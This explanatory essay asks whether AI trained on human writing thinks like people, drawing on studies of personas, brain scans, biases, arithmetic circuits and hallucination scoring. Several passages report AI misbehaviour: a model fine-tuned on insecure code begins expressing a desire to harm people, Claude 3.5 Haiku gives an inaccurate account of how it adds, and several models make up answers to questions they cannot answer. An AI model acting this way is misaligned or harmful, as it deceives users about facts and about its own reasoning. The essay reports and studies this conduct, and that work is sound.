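Airplanes were not trained on the output of birds, so a closer parallel to a language model would be a drone whose control system had learned by predicting the next movement in millions of recordings of bird flight. The drone might still have rotors, but it would probably swoop and bank somewhat as birds do, because its training rewarded those movements.

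Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who all work at Anthropic, describe something similar in language models in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. One of their examples is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. It learns to imitate a huge range of characters this way.

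In the second stage, developers train the model on conversations between a user and an "Assistant" to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. According to Marks and colleagues, this training mainly refines a character that the model could already imitate.

Their best evidence is that training on a narrow task can change a model's whole character. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a desire to harm people. The code contained nothing about harming people, but a programmer who secretly plants security flaws is more likely than most to be malicious. The wider change does not appear when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, because writing it is then not a sign of bad character. In another case, training on old-fashioned names for birds led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in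 the 1880s.

Other humanlike behaviour seems to be left over from human text. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending business promised to deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's training that directly rewards displays of emotion. However, Anthropic's short summary of the same work, *The persona selection model*, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm.

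The Assistant resembles human characters in its internal activity as well as its wording. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that appear when people in a text are sarcastic, secretive or flattering. If researchers artificially strengthen one of these patterns, the Assistant shows the corresponding trait.

All this makes it likely that AI trained on human writing will often act like a person, but it is weaker evidence about how the AI reaches its answers. A novelist who couldn't solve a murder can still write a convincing detective, and similarly a model can represent a human character by methods no human uses. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the character explains.

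### Griffiths's account of human limits

Another way to forecast how humanlike AI will be is to ask why people think as they do. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces many features of human thought to three limits: people have one lifetime in which to learn, one brain to compute with, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths argues that an AI system without one of these limits may lack the human traits that result from it.

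| Human limit | What people do because of it | When AI could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Learn from a few examples; explore when young and rely on what they know when older | When developers can collect more data |
| Computation | Break problems into parts and work towards subgoals | When the system can plan all the way to the final goal |
| Communication | Teach, use language and build institutions that store knowledge | When machines can copy data or weights directly |

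To survive, people had to learn to recognize dangers such as tigers from far fewer than thousands of examples. Even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience. By contrast, Griffiths calculates that a person speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to produce as much text as GPT-3's training data contained.

The brain's size and energy supply limit how much computation people can do, and the Rubik's cube illustrates how this limit affects the way they solve problems. Researchers used a great deal of computing to show that no position needs more than 20 moves. The shortest solutions follow no simple pattern, so a computer has to look them up in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and have subgoals, such as completing one side. Go experts have found some AI moves alien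 for a similar reason. The program chooses a move because it slightly improves the chance of winning many moves later, and the move may have no subgoal for a person to recognize.

Griffiths's account suggests that human traits that come from limits should disappear in AI as those limits do. Learning from little data should disappear first, and it largely has, since leading models train on far more text than anyone could read. The use of subgoals has persisted more. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it often cannot solve a hard problem in one step. Developers therefore train models to write out intermediate steps, many of which are subgoals that people recognize. The limits on communication have only partly disappeared. Copying a model's weights is easy, but AI agents working on different parts of a project usually exchange written messages because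 there is no easy way to merge what each has worked out.

A model can also learn a human trait from human writing without having the limit that produced the trait. Textbooks divide problems into small parts because people wrote them for other people. A model trained on textbooks may do the same even if it has enough computing power to solve the problems without dividing them. Griffiths's account should therefore be most accurate for systems that learn without human examples, such as AlphaZero.

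### Language models and brain scans

Researchers also use scans of people reading or listening to a text to score how similar language models are to brains, usually by regression. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies. One found that predictions of brain activity improved by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size. Two others also found that larger models did better.

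Other results suggest that the improvement stops early. One study in the review found that training on 100 million words, about as many as a child hears, gave nearly the highest similarity. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion weights predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 billion did worse. Image-recognition networks levelled off similarly.

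Lin, Zhu and Schuler argue in *Vectors from Larger Language Models* (2025) that even the early improvement may be misleading. A larger model represents each word with a longer list of numbers, and a regression may fit better when it has more numbers to use, regardless of what they represent. In one dataset, the regression learned from about 300 sentences per person, with up to 9,216 numbers for each sentence.

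The researchers first reproduced the usual result. They tested 25 models on two sets of brain scans and three sets of reading times, which measure how long people spend on each word. Larger models made better predictions on three of the five datasets. The researchers then tested a family of models called Pythia before and after training. The untrained versions had random weights, but their predictions also improved with size on four of the five datasets. This is possible because a random network's output still depends on which words it receives and in what order, and a regression can extract useful information from that output, such as a word's position in the sentence.

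Lin and colleagues then measured how much the trained models added to the predictions of untrained models of the same size. Training added less as the models grew, and on most of the datasets it added nothing at a few billion weights.

The evidence doesn't show that large models are nothing like brains. A large random network gives the regression so many features that it may account for some of what training would otherwise explain. Lin and colleagues also cite a study that controlled for size differently, by selecting the same number of units from every model, and found no trend. Similarity to the brain can therefore rise, stay level or fall with size, depending on the control, and nobody has shown that making a language model larger makes it think more like a person.

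Training data seems to matter more. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They compared two models with the same design and size: LLaMA-2-7B, trained mostly on English, and Baichuan2-7B, trained mostly on Chinese. The scores in the table are corrected for noise, so a perfect model would get 1.

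| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Each model was most similar to the brains of people who spoke its main language. The study covers only three languages, and a different institution scanned each group, but scanner differences cannot easily explain why the two models ranked the groups differently. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) notes that the reasons for the similarity remain unclear. The result fits well with one proposal it describes, that brains and models learn general features from similar input.

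A language model's similarity to the brain seems connected to its ability. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes training that deliberately made a model less similar to brain scans. The model became worse at language than a comparison model that kept its similarity. But training that removes whatever predicts a brain's response to words could easily remove knowledge of the words too.

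These studies are mostly about language, which is only part of thought. According to *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), the models match the brain's language network, a group of regions that respond selectively to language. A model could match those regions closely and still do mathematics or make plans in ways no person would.

### Biases and errors

Experiments have found that language models share some human biases and have others that people lack. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 Americans. People often judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people did. Unlike the people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded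 the question, so rewording it could reverse their advice.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases. If so, training meant to make the models better to talk to exaggerated one human bias and added one that people don't have. That would be some evidence against the idea that this second stage only refines a humanlike character.

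Some errors come from learning by prediction. In 2023 Thomas McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. It decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. The rule is the same in both cases, so a person who applied it letter by letter would be affected much less. The following year the group found a milder form of the same weakness in o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

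### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's method with its own account of that method. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They suppressed some patterns in its internal activity to see what changed.

The model used two processes at once to get 95. One estimated the total, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

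The model's explanation of how it adds probably differs from its internal method because the two come from different parts of the training. Human writing contains many explanations of carrying digits, so the model learned to produce one. Nobody showed it how to do the sum internally, and it learned a method that worked during training.

People also misreport how they reach decisions. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. Haiku's mistaken explanation is therefore quite humanlike, even though its arithmetic is not. A familiar-sounding explanation is thus poor evidence that a model used a familiar method.

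### Models that prove theorems and guess at facts

Late 2026 models have a very different mix of abilities from people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. Yet it made up answers to about half of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, which few mathematicians of that ability would do.

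Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from an independent firm, measures this habit with questions from fields such as law, health and software. The firm calls the result a hallucination rate and defines it as

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of all answers are wrong. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

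The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can use the October figures to estimate what three of the models did with every 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

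Claude Opus 5.5 got 7 more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 12 more wrong. If the two models knew the same facts, Opus gained those 7 points by guessing. An ordinary test would rank Opus higher, even though it would give users more than three times as many false answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, think that scoring of this kind is why the habit persists. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. They compare language models to students facing a hard exam. Suppose that a guess has a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer costs nothing, the expected score from guessing is p, which always beats the 0 for leaving a blank. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the expected score is

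p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and guessing pays only when p is above one half. Artificial Analysis (2025) makes the same complaint about most tests, which it says encourage AI companies to build models that attempt every question. When the firm introduced its own test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

The spread in hallucination rates, from 4 to 59 percent, suggests that training matters more than basic design. The leading models are probably all transformers, so that shared design cannot explain why they differ so much. Google's models also changed quickly. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88 percent of the questions that it did not answer correctly in an earlier version of the test. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's overall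 improvement to fewer hallucinations. Ability doesn't explain the spread either, because LFM3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion weights, had a rate of only 8 percent.

The comparison is not conclusive, because the companies have not published their full designs and Google may have changed more than the training. The figure also depends on the model's effort setting and on the test. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed at a rate of 11 percent on high effort but 4 percent on medium, where it reasons for less time. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI listed a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra on its launch page and later changed it to 2 percent, far below the 50 percent that Artificial Analysis measured.

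Basic design may still explain why models make factual errors at all. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that formal limits guarantee some hallucination and that training then amplifies it. No model can answer every question correctly, but a model can decline to answer, and one that declined every question would never guess. The limits therefore apply mainly to what a model can answer correctly, while developers have a lot of control over whether it guesses when it can't. Because developers can change guessing this much, it is a poor guide to whether future AI will think like people.

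### Whether longer reinforcement learning will make AI less humanlike

Most of the humanlike traits described so far come from predicting human text. Reinforcement learning rewards any method that raises the score, whether or not a person would use it. As developers devote more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, the influence of human writing could fade.

Developers have often limited how far a model can move from its starting point. In a common version, training maximizes

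average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets the size of the penalty. If training finds the best possible balance, the probability of each method is proportional to

P₀ × e^(score/β)

where P₀ is the probability that the starting model would use that method. Suppose that a familiar method has a P₀ of 99 percent and solves 60 percent of problems, while a strange one has a P₀ of 1 percent and solves 90 percent. With β at 0.1, the trained model uses the strange method about 17 percent of the time. With β at 0.05, it does so about 80 percent of the time. Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty altogether.

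Even then, training can reward only the methods the model tries. The model will try a method with a P₀ of 1 percent about once in every hundred attempts, but it will probably never try one with a P₀ of one in a trillion. Human writing therefore determines where the search begins, and the disagreement is about how far the search will go from there.

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning teaches models new methods. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that the original models, when allowed many attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as versions trained with reinforcement learning. The extra training seemed to make the models use good methods more often without adding new ones. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, and it solved some problems that the original never solved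 in any number of attempts they tried. Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

There are also signs that models' reasoning is drifting away from how people reason. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason by reinforcement learning without first showing it human examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's written reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek trained a later model with a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance.

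People who expect AI to become less humanlike and people who expect human writing to keep its influence make different predictions.

| What to observe | If reinforcement learning makes AI less humanlike | If human writing keeps its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | It becomes harder for people to follow unless developers reward clarity | It stays readable without a special reward |
| Solutions to hard problems | More of them lack subgoals that people recognize, as in Go | Most combine steps that people already use |
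| Training on a narrow bad habit | The effect stays narrow or spreads in ways that make no sense for a person | It keeps changing the whole character, as insecure code did |
| Patterns inside the model | Patterns learned from human text lose their meaning or their effect | The same patterns continue to control behaviour |

Whether advanced AI thinks like people will probably depend on the subject. In mathematics, programming and games, a computer can check the result, so training can reward a method that no person would think of. In conversation, much of the score comes from people's judgements or from models trained to imitate them, which favours replies that people like and understand. A single system could easily talk like a person and explain its work in familiar terms while using methods as unlike human reasoning as Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59.
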